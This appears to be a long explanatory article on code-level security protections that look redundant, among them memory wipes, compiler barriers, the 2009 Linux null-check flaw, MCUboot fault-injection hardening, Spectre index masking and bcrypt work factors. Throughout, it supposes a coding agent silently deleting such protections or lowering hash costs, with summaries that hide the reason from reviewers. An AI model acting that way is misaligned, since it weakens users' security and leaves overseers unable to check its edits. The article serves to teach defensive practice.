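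Compiler and library developers have disagreed about how much a function must do to serve that purpose. In *Implement memset_explicit*, a discussion about LLVM's C library, some wanted the function to flush the zeros from the processor's cache to main memory, so that an attacker who took the memory chips would not find the old value. Others replied that the standard does not require this and that existing wiping functions do not do it. Most later replies favoured an ordinary `memset` followed by a compiler barrier, which is how the GNU C Library implements the older `explicit_bzero`. This seems a sensible minimum, since the main need is to stop the compiler from deleting the write.

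Support for `memset_explicit()` is still spreading. The GNU C Library, which most Linux systems use, added it in version 2.43. Eisentraut's *Check for memset_explicit() and explicit_memset()* also lists NetBSD 11 and FreeBSD 15 as supporting it, and makes the function the first choice for the PostgreSQL database where it is available. In June 2025, Felker wrote in *c23 memset_explicit()* that work on merging C23 features into the C library musl had not yet begun.

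`explicit_bzero` is still a good choice for programs that must run on older systems, but Gnulib's *13.69.1 explicit_bzero* recommends `memset_explicit` for new code. The C11 function `memset_s` should also be safe from the optimizer, but it is in an optional part of the standard that few C libraries implement.

Rust programmers mostly rely on a library. RustCrypto's *zeroize 1.9.0* combines volatile writes with memory fences to keep the compiler from reordering or dropping the writes. A programmer can call it directly or put a secret inside a `Zeroizing` wrapper, which erases the secret automatically when it goes out of scope, even if the function exits early. To an agent, the wrapper may look like an unnecessary layer around an array, and removing it doesn't change the program's output.

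Go has taken a broader approach with a package called `runtime/secret`. A program passes a function to `secret.Do`, which runs it and then erases the registers and stack that it used. According to Go's *secret* (2026), the package was still experimental in August 2026 and worked only on Linux, on two types of processor. On other systems, `secret.Do` calls the function with no protection, so a developer or agent working on a Mac could remove the call and measure no difference. The protection now also covers goroutines (Go's lightweight threads) that the function starts, according to the notes for version 1.27 (Go, 2026).

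### Checking the compiled program

Source code doesn't show whether a wipe survives compilation, so the check must also cover the compiler's output. *zeroize-audit*, a Claude Code add-on from the security company Trail of Bits, does this for C, C++ and Rust. It first searches the source for variables whose names, types and annotations suggest they hold secrets, and checks whether the code wipes each one completely.

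The tool then compiles the program at `-O0`, `-O1` and `-O2` and compares the results in LLVM's intermediate representation, a form between source code and machine code. If a wipe is present at `-O0` and missing at a higher level, the optimizer removed it. A wipe that disappears at `-O1` was probably removed by simple dead-store elimination, and one that disappears only at `-O2` by a more aggressive optimization. It also searches the assembly code for secrets that the compiler has spilled from registers or left on the stack.

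The agent may report that a compiler removed a wipe only if it has the comparison to prove it. A finding counts as confirmed if two independent signals support it, and as likely if only one does. If the only evidence is a suspicious variable name, a person has to review the finding. For each finding, the agent writes a small program to demonstrate the problem, then compiles and runs it.

The instructions also list excuses that the agent must reject, including that `memset` is sufficient and that the code is in a "hot path" (code that runs very often). If the excuse is a hot path, the agent should measure the effect on performance before anyone trades security for speed.

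This would catch the rewritten `wipe` function if somebody runs the audit on the right build. Under its instructions, the tool should not be used for general code review or for refactoring unrelated to sensitive data, so a cleanup like the one that rewrote `wipe` would not normally trigger it. The project must also compile. The default list of accepted wiping functions does not include `memset_explicit`, so a team that adopts this C23 function should add it to the configuration.

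### Copies that a wipe misses

In the 2002 GCC discussion, Weimer made a more basic objection, calling correct wiping "only a very weak form of protection". He wrote that there was no way to tell the compiler that some data is critical and must not be copied. The makers of wiping functions largely agree. Gnulib describes `explicit_bzero` as an approximation that does not in general erase the information, because copies may exist elsewhere on the machine. RustCrypto's *Crate zeroize* warns that the library cannot clear registers and misses copies made when Rust moves a value or enlarges a buffer.

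Secrets are harder to erase in garbage-collected languages, where the runtime controls when memory is freed. Many of these languages store text in strings that a program cannot overwrite, so the login handler reads the password into a byte buffer instead. If an agent changes line 8 to return an ordinary string for convenience, line 15 may no longer have anything it can erase. Some runtimes also move objects and leave the old bytes behind. Even with Go's `secret.Do`, heap memory keeps its contents until the garbage collector determines that the program no longer uses it.

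The objection is right that a wipe does not guarantee that a secret is gone. The value of an incomplete wipe depends on the attack. An attacker with a full memory image needs only one surviving copy. An attacker who gets a few kilobytes at a time, as with Heartbleed, is more likely to find the secret if there are more copies and they last longer, so removing even some of them helps. Overwriting a short password takes almost no time, so an agent gains little by deleting the wipe.

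An agent can safely remove some wipes. Of the 51 that Yang and colleagues found deleted, 19 covered data they considered non-sensitive, such as memory addresses. Wiping made-up passwords in a test is also unnecessary. An agent can also replace a slow wipe with a faster one that still survives optimization. OpenSSL 1.0.2 did this by replacing its elaborate calculation with a call to `memset` through a volatile function pointer, although the later tests with gcc suggest that a memory barrier would have been better.

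A second wipe of the same buffer is also redundant, as long as the first one works. In the backup program Tarsnap, Yang and colleagues found a plain `memset` directly after a call to the project's own wiping function, so the compiler did no harm by removing the `memset`. But Tarsnap's function is called `insecure_memzero`. An agent removing one of the two lines might well delete that call because of its name and keep the `memset`, which the compiler would then remove, leaving the buffer unwiped.

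## Code that stops the compiler from optimizing

A wipe survives optimization only if something stops the compiler from removing it, such as the memory barriers that Daniel and colleagues tested. Programmers use similar devices to protect repeated checks, masks and calculations that must take a fixed time. These devices only restrict what the compiler may assume or change, so a person or an agent can delete them without altering the program's outputs. The compiler may then remove the protection from the machine code, sometimes only at certain optimization levels or after a compiler upgrade.

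In GCC and Clang, a compiler barrier is usually an assembly statement that contains no instructions but declares that it may read or change memory. *The Security Implications Of Compiler Optimizations On Cryptography* (Shivarpatna Venkatesh, Handadi and Mory, 2019) describes a more reliable version in Linux's `memzero_explicit`, which also passes the statement the address of the cleared buffer. Another kind of barrier declares that it changes a single variable, so the compiler must discard what it had deduced about that variable's value.

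A programmer can also mark a function with an attribute. The attribute `noinline` stops the compiler from copying the function into its callers, where the compiler might work out from the surrounding code that the function's work is unnecessary. The attribute `used` makes the compiler keep a function that seems to have no caller. Other attributes turn off optimization for one function, and a programmer can do the same for a whole source file by setting the build file to compile it at `-O0`. Shivarpatna Venkatesh and colleagues call this an extreme measure because it slows the program so much. A project-wide flag usually turns off a single optimization in every file.

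| Device | Typical form | How it looks to someone tidying up |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler barrier | `__asm__ volatile("" ::: "memory")` | An assembly statement with nothing in it |
| Function attribute | `__attribute__((noinline))` | A leftover from debugging, on a small function with one caller |
| Unoptimized file | `CFLAGS_check.o = -O0` | A debugging setting that makes one file slow |
| Project-wide flag | `-fno-delete-null-pointer-checks` | An old entry in a long list of flags, with no comment |

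Settings in build files are probably the easiest to lose. An agent that speeds up a build or moves a project to a different build system may never open the source files that depend on a flag. The program still compiles without the flag and usually runs at least as fast.

### The null check that GCC deleted

In 2009 a flaw in the Linux kernel showed how a compiler can delete a security check that is plainly visible in the source. The function `tun_chr_poll` belongs to a driver for virtual network devices, which programs reach through the file `/dev/net/tun`. CERT's *Do not dereference null pointers* reproduces the faulty code, which begins like this:

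```
1  struct tun_struct *tun = __tun_get(tfile);
2  struct sock *sk = tun->sk;
3  unsigned int mask = 0;
4
5  if (!tun)
6      return POLLERR;
```

Line 1 looks up the device. If there is none, `tun` is a null pointer, which normally means address zero. Line 5 checks for this and returns an error, but line 2 has already read the field `sk` through the pointer. Reading through a null pointer is undefined in C, so the compiler may assume that it never happens. GCC could therefore treat `tun` as non-null after line 2 and delete the check on line 5 as redundant.

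GCC's developers made this assumption because reading address zero crashes most programs. Teo (2009), in the Red Hat bug report *kernel*, quotes the GCC manual's statement that the compiler assumes using a null pointer "would have halted the program". But some systems let a program place its own memory at address zero, so an attacker could put a fake device there, and line 2 would read the attacker's data without crashing.

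Because the check was missing from the machine code, the function carried on with the fake device instead of returning an error. According to NVD's *CVE-2009-1897*, ordinary users of kernel versions 2.6.30 and 2.6.30.1 could gain extra privileges this way. Red Hat's *CVE-2009-1897* traces the flaw to an earlier bug fix and lists only one affected Red Hat kernel, a beta version.

Kozlowski (2009) corrected the function on 6 July by moving the read of `tun->sk` below the check. Five days later Lawall (2009) proposed the same change, using Coccinelle, a tool that searches C code for a pattern and rewrites it. Lawall wrote that the read should move "if the NULL test is necessary". A coding agent that finds a check after the pointer's first use could likewise move the read, or it could delete the check as redundant, which would also silence any warning. Deleting the check would make the compiler's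 error-prone optimization permanent, because no compiler setting can restore a check that is missing from the source. The agent should therefore move the read unless it can show that the pointer is never null.

Fixing one function did not rule out the same mistake elsewhere in the kernel. Eugene Teo wrote a patch that added `-fno-delete-null-pointer-checks` to the kernel's main build file, and Kroah-Hartman (2009), in *Add -fno-delete-null-pointer-checks to gcc CFLAGS*, circulated it for the 2.6.30 stable release. To demonstrate the flag's effect, Teo reintroduced an old bug of the same kind in another driver and compiled it with and without the flag. Without it, the compiler removed the two machine instructions that performed the check. Teo acknowledged that the proper fix was to stop using pointers before testing them, and offered the flag as a way to make such bugs harder to exploit.

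The flag therefore protects against undiscovered and future mistakes. If the kernel contained no misplaced checks today, removing the flag would break nothing and no test could show a difference. The patch did not add a comment beside the flag in the build file, so the reason for it is only in the commit message.

The same optimization caused ordinary bugs in other low-level software. A participant in coreboot's *Makefiles question* had spent a week looking for a related problem in the boot loader U-Boot, and found it only by reading the assembly code. In the boot loader barebox, GCC removed the rest of a function after a read from address zero, where one chip keeps valid data, so Hauer added the flag in *Build with -fno-delete-null-pointer-checks*. Tests on that chip would probably catch the flag's removal, but tests of the Linux kernel probably would not. A compiler warning would help in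 both cases, and Sabin (2009) asked in *Linux 2.6.30+/SELinux/RHEL5 test kernel 0day, exploiting the unexploitable* why GCC did not offer one.

### Checking the same thing twice

Some attackers have physical access to the device they are attacking. They can make its chip skip an instruction by briefly disturbing the power supply or clock, or by aiming an electromagnetic pulse or a laser at the chip. Engineers call this fault injection, and they call a single disturbance a glitch. Ban and Hu note in *Physical attack mitigation in Trusted Firmware-M* that companies sell the equipment with good documentation and many examples, so attackers need less and less skill.

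MCUboot is a boot loader for small chips, which checks that a device's firmware is genuine before running it. Trusted Firmware-M, security software for Arm microcontrollers, uses it by default. Ban (2020), in *HW Fault Injection Mitigation*, explains that such startup code takes the same time on every run, so an attacker can easily try a thousand times to hit the right moment. In shortened form, the original check was:

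```
1  rc = boot_go(&rsp);     /* 0 if the firmware is genuine */
2  if (rc != 0) {
3      while (1) ;         /* stop here for good */
4  }
5  do_boot();
```

Suppose the attacker has installed altered firmware, so `boot_go` returns -1. A compiler typically translates line 2 into a comparison followed by a jump, which takes the processor to the endless loop on line 3 if `rc` is not zero. A single glitch that makes the processor skip this jump is enough to start the altered firmware, because the processor continues to the next instruction, which belongs to line 5.

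The hardened version tests the result twice. With its macros written out and simplified, it looks like this:

```
1  if ((rc != SUCCESS) || !fih_delay() || !(SUCCESS == rc))
2      panic();
3  do_boot();
```

The same glitch now makes the chip skip the jump after the first comparison. The processor calls `fih_delay()`, which can pause for a random time and always returns 1, so `!fih_delay()` is false. It then compares the two values again. They still differ, so the whole condition is true and the boot loader calls `panic()`, which never returns. The attacker needs another glitch at the second comparison, and with the random delay switched on, the right moment changes on each attempt.

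The condition in line 1 reduces to `rc != SUCCESS`, because `!(SUCCESS == rc)` means the same thing and `!fih_delay()` is always false. With this change, the boot loader would still accept genuine firmware and reject altered firmware in every ordinary test. A compiler could make the same simplification, so the code declares these variables `volatile` to prevent it.

An agent could make many similar mistakes in the rest of MCUboot's hardening. One macro sets a variable and immediately checks that it has that value. A function that compares two blocks of memory checks after its loop that the counter reached the end. The failure routine in Coles and Ban (2020), in *boot*, contains nine identical jumps back to its own start, although only the first should ever run. The value for success is `0x1AAAAAAA` because a glitch often resets a register to zero, but an agent could easily replace this constant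 with 0.

Coles and Ban recorded many of these reasons in comments. For example, they explain that one variable, which never changes, exists to keep the compiler from optimizing away the double check. An agent that reads the comments has much better information here than it would in the login handler.

Even specialists can get a double check wrong. In the first version, the inequality test joined its two comparisons with "and", so the boot loader stopped only if both came out unequal. A glitch that made either comparison come out equal would have let altered firmware through. The second comparison gave the attacker another target and added no protection against this kind of fault. Grand later rewrote the test in *fih* as the exact opposite of the equality test.

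Ban measured the effect of the early hardening with an emulator, a program that imitates the chip. A script simulated skipped instructions in the critical code and recorded how often a corrupted image still booted:

| Profile | Protections | Attacks simulated | Corrupted image booted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFF | None | 560 | 31 (5.5%) |
| LOW | Counter that detects skipped function calls, hardened failure loop | 855 | 12 (1.4%) |
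| MEDIUM | The same, plus unusual constants and doubled variables and checks | 1,275 | 3 (0.2%) |

The percentages exaggerate the improvement somewhat, because hardened code has more instructions to skip and therefore more tests. The fall from 31 successful attacks to 3 is a fairer measure. The hardening took an extra 2.6 kilobytes of storage. The emulator simulated only skipped instructions, but real glitches can also corrupt registers and data. NCC Group, a security company, describes a stricter goal called double glitch resistance, in which an attacker needs at least three faults to get past a check.

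An agent can also remove all of this without touching the boot loader's source. In both projects, a build option sets the level of protection, and the default is OFF. In MCUboot, OFF turns the macros into plain comparisons. If an agent drops the option from a build file, the source still contains every hardened call, but the compiled boot loader makes a single check. Ban and Hu advise developers to inspect the compiled assembly, because the compiler can also remove the protection.

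### Limiting an index that has already passed a check

Even without a glitch, a processor can run the code after a check before the check finishes. When a processor reaches a branch and is still waiting for the data that decides it, it predicts the outcome and continues. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results. This is called speculative execution. It makes programs much faster, but the discarded work can leave traces. In Spectre attacks, which became public in January 2018, an attacker uses those traces to read secrets.

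The Linux kernel's defence against one form of the attack is a helper called `array_index_nospec`. In this example, the array has 16 elements, numbered 0 to 15:

```
1  if (index < 16) {
2      index = array_index_nospec(index, 16);
3      value = array[index];
4  }
```

Suppose an attacker supplies the index 200. The program rejects it on line 1. But if the attacker has already supplied many valid indexes, the processor may predict that this one will pass too. Without line 2, the processor would then read `array[200]` before the check finishes. That location is outside the array and may hold part of a secret.

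The processor soon detects the error and discards the value. However, the Linux kernel's *Speculation* documentation explains that later code may already have used the value as an index into a second array. That read loads one part of the second array into the cache, the processor's small, fast memory, where it stays. An attacker who can time reads of the second array can find which part is fast to read and use that to work out the secret value.

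Line 2 prevents this with arithmetic. The source code of the Linux kernel (2018) calculates a mask, a number whose bits decide which bits of the index to keep:

```
mask  = ~(index | (size - 1 - index)) >> 63
index = index & mask
```

On a 64-bit machine, the formula copies one bit into all 64 positions. The table follows it for a valid index and for 200:

| Step | Index 5 | Index 200 |
|---|---|---|
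| `size - 1 - index` | 10 | -185 |
| First bit after combining this with the index (`\|`) | 0 | 1, because the number is negative |
| First bit after inverting (`~`) | 1 | 0 |
| Mask after copying that bit everywhere (`>> 63`) | All ones | All zeros |
| `index & mask` | 5 | 0 |

When the processor runs ahead with index 200, it reads `array[0]` instead of memory outside the array. The calculation contains no branch for the processor to mispredict.

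Under the rules of C, line 2 has no effect, because line 1 ensures that the index is below 16 and the helper returns every such index unchanged. A compiler could deduce this and delete the mask, so the helper first applies a barrier called `OPTIMIZER_HIDE_VAR` to the index. According to a comment in the helper, the compiler does not consider the values the index may have during speculation.

An agent can break the protection by deleting line 2 because it looks like a repeated check, or by deleting the barrier inside the helper. The second edit would be worse because the compiler could then drop the mask from any call to the helper, even though every call would remain in the source, as with the rewritten `wipe` function. A test with index 200 would not reveal either edit, because the program would still reject the index.

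The limit is unnecessary where no attacker can influence the index, as with a simple loop counter. The four lines above don't show where the index comes from, so an agent has to trace it back to its origin, possibly through several files. An agent may also meet the same pattern under another name outside Linux, such as in Zephyr, an operating system for small devices, whose version is documented in *speculation.h File Reference*.

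### Giving compilers the missing information

All these devices hide something from the compiler, because C has few ways to state a security requirement directly. D'Silva and colleagues, who named the correctness-security gap, identified three properties that cryptographic code needs but compilers are not guaranteed to preserve. As Shivarpatna Venkatesh and colleagues summarize them, the code's side effects, its path through the program and its memory accesses must not depend on the secret.

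Programmers try to prevent these optimizations with carefully written C, but the results are unreliable. Simon and colleagues (2018) examined four ways of choosing between two values without revealing which one the program chose. Shivarpatna Venkatesh and colleagues report that the safety of the compiled code varied with the compiler version and the optimization level. A developer who checks the machine code must therefore check it again after each compiler upgrade.

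Simon and colleagues addressed this by adding a function to Clang, `__builtin_ct_choose(condition, x, y)`, which returns one of two values in constant time. On 64-bit x86 processors, the compiler translates it into a conditional move, an instruction that selects a value without branching. This is better than source code that happens to compile correctly, because the compiler is designed to keep the selection constant-time. The function's name also gives an agent some indication of its purpose, unlike a string of bitwise operations.

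In *Secure Optimization Through Opaque Observations* (2021), Vu, Cohen and colleagues proposed a more general method. A programmer marks a point in the code and names the values that must exist there, such as a buffer full of zeros at the end of a function. The compiler treats this "observation" as a use of the values, so it can't remove the calculation that produces them.

The observation can also return its input as a value that the compiler must treat as unknown, which is what "opaque" means in the title. This matters for repeated checks because the compiler can delete a comparison between two copies of a variable if it can prove that they are equal, as it can after an ordinary assignment. If one copy comes from an opaque observation, the compiler cannot prove this and must keep the comparison. It can still optimize everything else.

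An earlier system by some of the same researchers inserted volatile operations automatically, but these could be too slow for protections that add a check every few instructions. The newer method needed almost no changes to LLVM's individual optimizations, and the researchers proved it correct for a simplified programming language. The proof assumes that the program has no undefined behaviour, so it would not cover the kernel's misplaced null check, where undefined behaviour caused the problem. An agent can still delete an observation annotation, but the annotation at least shows what the programmer wanted to keep, unlike an empty assembly statement.

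Little of this research had reached ordinary C programmers by August 2024. On the newsgroup comp.compilers, John Levine passed on cryptographers' complaints about optimizers and asked what work had followed the paper by Simon and colleagues. Thompson (2024), in *Crypto friendly optimization*, suggested `memset_explicit`, which protects only memory wipes. For repeated checks and constant-time code, programmers still relied largely on barriers, `volatile` and inspection of the machine code.

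### Removing a protection on purpose

Sometimes removing a slow protection is the right decision. In 2025 Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, decided with Intel to drop the Spectre protections from Ubuntu's version of Intel's Compute Runtime, which lets programs use a graphics chip for general calculations. According to Slashdot's *Ubuntu To Disable Intel Graphics Security Mitigations To Boost GPU Performance*, this could make such calculations up to 20% faster. Canonical planned the change for Ubuntu 25.10, using the existing build option `NEO_DISABLE_MITIGATIONS`.

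According to the explanation quoted in Schneier (2025), *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections*, the security teams of both companies agreed that the kernel already dealt with Spectre, so the extra protection in the runtime was no longer worth the lost performance. Anyone running a modified kernel without the Spectre patches would get a warning from the runtime's build. Club386's *Intel Arc GPUs gain 20% compute performance when disabling security mitigations* adds that Intel's published packages already left the protections out.

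Schneier agreed with the decision because Spectre attacks are hard to carry out and attackers have easier options. Tom's Hardware, by contrast, called the security risk "unknown" in the headline of *Disabling Intel Graphics Security Mitigations boosts compute performance*. Readers could debate the decision because the companies had named the protection, the expected gain and the other defence they were relying on.

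A coding agent that deletes a call to `array_index_nospec` might also have a good reason, such as an index that no outsider can influence. But if its summary mentions only a redundant operation, a reviewer can't check that reason. Because Canonical recorded that its decision depends on the kernel's protections, anyone who later wants to turn those off for speed can see that the graphics runtime relies on them. If an agent had silently removed the runtime's protections, the next agent could remove the kernel's as well, and reviewers couldn't tell from either edit that the machine now had neither.

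## Deliberately slow password hashing

A compiler must not change the bcrypt cost factor on line 1 of the login handler, but a programmer or a coding agent can lower it without causing a test to fail.

To check a login, a server hashes the password it receives and compares the result with the stored hash. Someone who has stolen the database can do the same with guessed passwords on their own computers, where no rate limit applies. If each hash takes a quarter of a second, users hardly notice the wait at login, but a billion guesses would take the thief about eight years on a single processor core of the same speed.

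Ordinary hash functions such as MD5 and SHA-256 give no such protection because they are designed to be fast. A salt, a random value that the server mixes into each password and stores beside the hash, stops a thief from looking up hashes in a precomputed table and forces them to attack each account separately. But a thief who has both the salt and the hash can still test guesses very quickly, according to *Password hashing*, a developer's history of the problem.

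### Work factors

Password hashing schemes therefore have a work factor, a setting that fixes how much computation or memory one hash costs.

| Scheme | Work factor | Effect of raising it | Recommended minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| bcrypt | Cost | Each step doubles the work | 10, and preferably 12 or more |
| PBKDF2 with SHA-256 | Iterations | Work grows in proportion | 600,000 |
| Argon2id | Memory, passes over that memory, and lanes that can run in parallel | More memory or more passes make each guess dearer | 19 MiB, 2 passes and 1 lane, or 46 MiB, 1 pass and 1 lane |

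The bcrypt and Argon2id values come from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, as summarized in NHI Mgmt Group's *Argon2id, bcrypt, and scrypt*. OWASP prefers Argon2id for new systems. *The Complete Guide to Password Hashing* gives the PBKDF2 figure, which is for systems that must meet the US government's FIPS rules on cryptography.

The bcrypt cost is an exponent, so cost 12 means 2^12, or 4,096, rounds of hashing, and cost 4 means 16. Argon2id's memory use is also part of the defence. Debian's *passwords.txt*, a copy of the manual for the web framework Django, explains that bcrypt and PBKDF2 need little memory, so an attacker with enough hardware can run many guesses in parallel. With Argon2id set to use 19 MiB per hash, a hundred simultaneous logins take almost 2 GiB of the server's memory, so an agent asked to reduce memory use has a reason to lower the setting even if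 nobody has complained about speed.

Recommended values rise as computers get faster. An older OWASP standard, reproduced in Cornucopia's *Credential Storage*, specified "typically at least 100,000 iterations" of PBKDF2. In October 2022, firaja's *Align default values to OWASP recommended* gave OWASP's figure as 310,000, about half of today's. An agent that copies a number from an old tutorial can therefore weaken a newer setting while appearing to follow expert advice.

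The US standards agency NIST avoids this problem by not specifying a number. Its *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of guideline SP 800-63B-4, requires services to salt passwords and hash them with a suitable password hashing scheme. It recommends that services set the cost factor "as high as practical without negatively impacting verifier performance", raise it over time and record it with each hash. An agent with a speed target could read the words about performance as permission to lower the cost factor, although NIST is recommending the highest one the server can handle.

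NIST also recommends hashing or encrypting each password hash with a secret key that the service stores separately from the hashes. A thief who has the database but not the key can't check password guesses against the hashes. In the code, this step can look like hashing the same thing twice. If an agent removes it, existing users can no longer log in, but a test that creates a new account and then logs in will still pass.

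### What a lower cost saves an attacker

Suppose an attacker can try 1,000 guesses a second against a bcrypt hash at cost 12. The rate is assumed, to keep the arithmetic simple, and a real one would depend on the attacker's hardware. Suppose also that the user's password was drawn at random from 2^30 equally likely ones, about a billion. On average, the attacker finds it after trying half of them:

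```
average guesses    2^30 / 2 = 2^29         = 536,870,912
at cost 12         536,870,912 / 1,000     = 536,871 seconds, or 6.2 days

cost 4 is cheaper by 2^(12 - 4)            = 256 times
at cost 4          536,870,912 / 256,000   = 2,097 seconds, or 35 minutes
```

The ratio of 256 holds whatever the attacker's real speed is. How much it matters depends on the password. With the same assumed rate, the average search takes:

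| Password drawn from | Cost 12 | Cost 10 | Cost 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^20 (about a million) | 9 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 seconds |
| 2^30 (about a billion) | 6.2 days | 37 hours | 35 minutes |
| 2^40 (about a trillion) | 17 years | 4.4 years | 25 days |

An attacker can guess a very weak password quickly at any of these settings. Slower settings mostly help protect passwords of medium strength, because the attacker may give up or users may have time to change them. People don't choose passwords at random, so a real attacker would try common ones first and find many of them sooner than the table suggests.

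A long random secret doesn't need a slow hash, because there are too many possibilities to try even at high speed. For one-time recovery codes, which the service generates at random, NIST requires only an approved hash function, with extra rules for short codes. The same program can therefore correctly use a slow hash for passwords and a fast one for recovery codes. An agent that switches everything to the fast hash for consistency would remove the passwords' protection against high-speed guessing.

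### How the cost gets lowered

A speed target is the most direct reason for an agent to lower the bcrypt cost. If a team wants logins to finish within 100 milliseconds, the hash alone may take longer than that. *Increasing the default BCrypt cost*, a proposal for PHP, timed the function on a common type of cloud processor at 244 milliseconds for cost 12 and 59 milliseconds for cost 10. If the hash alone exceeds the target, speeding up the database lookup cannot fix the problem, so an agent should report the conflict instead of lowering the cost on line 1.

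Sometimes password hashing slows a program because the program does it too often. PHP 8.4 raised its default bcrypt cost from 10 to 12, which quadrupled the work. After upgrading, a user of the wiki software PmWiki found that each request took about three seconds longer. *performance impaired with php 8.4/bcrypt/'nopass'* (2025), the PmWiki bug report, traced the delay to code that handles a special "nopass" value. An agent could hide such a delay by restoring cost 10, but if the program hashes the same fixed value on every request, it can store the result once and keep the higher cost for real passwords.

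Slow tests create the same pressure. desrosj reported in *Improve performance of bcrypt related unit tests* that WordPress's tests on PHP 8.4 kept exceeding their 20-minute limit. Another developer found that WordPress's switch to bcrypt had lengthened the test run from 7 or 8 minutes to 14 or 15, because the tests created more than 1,240 users and hashed a password for each. The developers first made more tests share users. Then johnbillion (2025) lowered the bcrypt cost to 5 for the tests only, which was expected to shorten the run from 13 or 14 minutes to 9 or 10. PHP's minimum is 4, so tests that check how WordPress responds to a lower cost could still reduce it by one.

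Django projects often use MD5 to hash passwords in their tests. A ticket in Django's bug tracker recommended this after a slower default hash had doubled the running time of some test suites. It also warned that such tests can't reveal faults in the hash used by the live service, so a project needs a separate test of that hash's work factor.

A test setting becomes dangerous when the live service can load it. A snippet on GitHub Gist offers two ways to set up MD5 for Django tests. One puts it in a separate file of test settings, and the other puts it in the base settings behind a condition, roughly like this:

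```
TESTING = 'test' in sys.argv
if TESTING:
    PASSWORD_HASHERS = ['django.contrib.auth.hashers.MD5PasswordHasher']
```

The condition is true if any word in the command that started the program is exactly `test`. A live process would also use MD5 if it were started with `test` as the name of a customer or region. An agent that merges settings files could drop the condition.

On a service with existing users, somebody would soon notice this mistake because those users could not log in. Django can check a stored password only if its scheme is in the `PASSWORD_HASHERS` list, and the list would contain only MD5. An agent asked to fix the logins might add the old schemes back after MD5. Everyone could then log in again, but Django would still store every new password with MD5, because it uses the first scheme in the list for new passwords.

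### How a lower cost reaches existing accounts

A bcrypt hash includes its own cost factor, which the checking function reads. A hash that starts with `$2y$10$`, for example, has cost 10. Existing hashes therefore keep their old cost after someone lowers the setting. The login handler above never replaces a stored hash, so lowering the setting on line 1 would weaken only the hashes of new accounts. It would also make the dummy hash on line 13 faster than a check of an old account.

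Many services replace hashes at login, when they briefly have the password itself. This lets them make hashing slower without asking users for new passwords, but it can also spread a faster, weaker setting to existing accounts. According to the Django manual distributed by Debian, Django updates stored hashes after a project increases "(or decreasing)" the iterations of PBKDF2, the rounds of bcrypt or the settings of Argon2. It also moves any account that uses another scheme to the first one in the project's list. The manual calls this upgrading, but if MD5 comes first, Django will replace each user's hash with an MD5 hash at their next login.

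PHP leaves the replacement to the programmer, but its *password_needs_rehash* function works in the same way. According to the PHP manual, it checks whether a hash matches the chosen algorithm and options, and returns true if it does not. The manual's example then stores a new hash. A test script on MetaCPAN tries a hash of cost 10 against costs of 9, 10 and 11, and its comments confirm that the PHP function also returns true when the chosen cost is lower. An application can avoid this by replacing a hash only when the new cost is higher.

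In both systems, an agent that lowers one setting can weaken the stored password hashes of existing users, starting with those who log in most often. Raising the setting again repairs each account only at its next login. A project that can't wait can wrap the weak hashes by running each one through a slow scheme, which doesn't require the password. Django's manual shows how to do this for MD5 and gives an estimate of several minutes for several thousand users. Neither repair protects the hashes in a copy of the database that somebody has already stolen.

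### The LastPass breach

In 2022, attackers stole backups of about 30 million customer vaults from the password manager LastPass, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Trace $35m in Stolen Crypto to LastPass Breach*. Each vault held a customer's passwords and notes, encrypted with a key made from their master password. A thief could guess master passwords offline but had to repeat the slow key calculation for every guess, as with a stolen login hash.

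The *Penalty Notice* (2025) from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, records that LastPass made the key with a default of 100,100 rounds of PBKDF2, and that users could change the number. The default roughly matched OWASP's older advice but was less than a third of the 310,000 rounds that OWASP recommended by October 2022. Attacking an account set to 5,000 rounds would have taken about a twentieth of the computation needed at the default. Server load was a poor reason to keep the number low, since this calculation ran on the customer's own device.

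TRM Labs' *TRM Traces Stolen Crypto from 2022 LastPass Breach* links the stolen vaults to cryptocurrency thefts through 2024 and 2025. The company, which analyses cryptocurrency payments, traced about $28 million up to early 2025 and another $7 million in September 2025. It said in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Historic LastPass breach enabling cryptocurrency theft, investigation reveals* that it compared movements of money with the pattern it expected from the breach. It did not connect the thefts to individual LastPass accounts.

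Red Sky Alliance's *2025 Cryptocurrency Theft Connected to 2022 LastPass Breach* reports that the US Secret Service seized more than $23 million in 2025 and said that attackers had obtained victims' keys by decrypting stolen vault data. Agents found no sign of phishing or malware on the victims' devices.

This is hard to reconcile with the ICO's *LastPass UK Ltd* (2025), which states that the most sensitive data "remained encrypted at all times". The data may have been encrypted when it left LastPass, but the statement can't be true of a vault whose master password a thief later guessed. The regulator fined LastPass £1,228,283 because staff could reach sensitive company credentials from personal devices and link their work and private accounts, not because of the number of hashing rounds.

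None of these investigations separates the effect of low iteration counts from that of weak master passwords, so they don't show how many thefts a higher count would have prevented. LastPass treated both as relevant when it told customers after the breach that they might want to reset their master password, depending on its strength and their "iteration count setting". But a new master password could not protect the stolen copy of a vault, so customers who kept cryptocurrency keys in theirs had to move the money to new wallets.

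### What a slow hash costs the server

The main objection to high cost factors is that the server has to do the work too. At cost 12, a hash takes 244 milliseconds, so one processor core can check about four logins a second, compared with 17 at cost 10. A site with 100 logins a second would need about 24 cores for hashing at cost 12 and six at cost 10. PHP's proposal acknowledged that busy sites might need more servers, or might stay at cost 10 if they considered it adequate against the attacks they expected. All 25 voters on the first question supported an increase, but the vote on its size was almost even, with 14 votes for cost 12 and 12 votes for cost 11.

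An attacker can also keep the server busy by sending many false logins. During WordPress's move to bcrypt, mslavco raised this concern in *Use bcrypt for password hashing; updating old hashes* about a WordPress interface that lets one request contain many calls. In mslavco's test, the old hash took 1.7 milliseconds, while bcrypt took 64 at cost 10 and 219 at cost 12. Legitimate users can also cause a surge in load after an upgrade. In Django's *Methodology for increasing the number of PBKDF2 iterations* (2015), Tim Graham worried that a higher iteration count could act like a denial-of-service attack, because Django would compute new hashes as users logged in.

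The objection is a good reason to measure the load and to refuse excess attempts before hashing anything, as line 5 of the login handler does. It is a weaker reason to lower the work factor, since an attacker who can send unlimited requests can overload a server that uses a faster hash by sending more of them. WordPress adopted bcrypt despite the concern, and its developers reported that only their test suite slowed down, although their performance tests did not simulate an attack.

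Developers choose a cost by timing the hash on the machine that will run it. The PHP manual includes a script that looks for the highest cost that keeps hashing within 350 milliseconds, a limit the manual describes as suitable for interactive logins. For Argon2, Django's manual advises setting the number of lanes and the memory to what the server can spare, then adjusting the number of passes until the time is acceptable.

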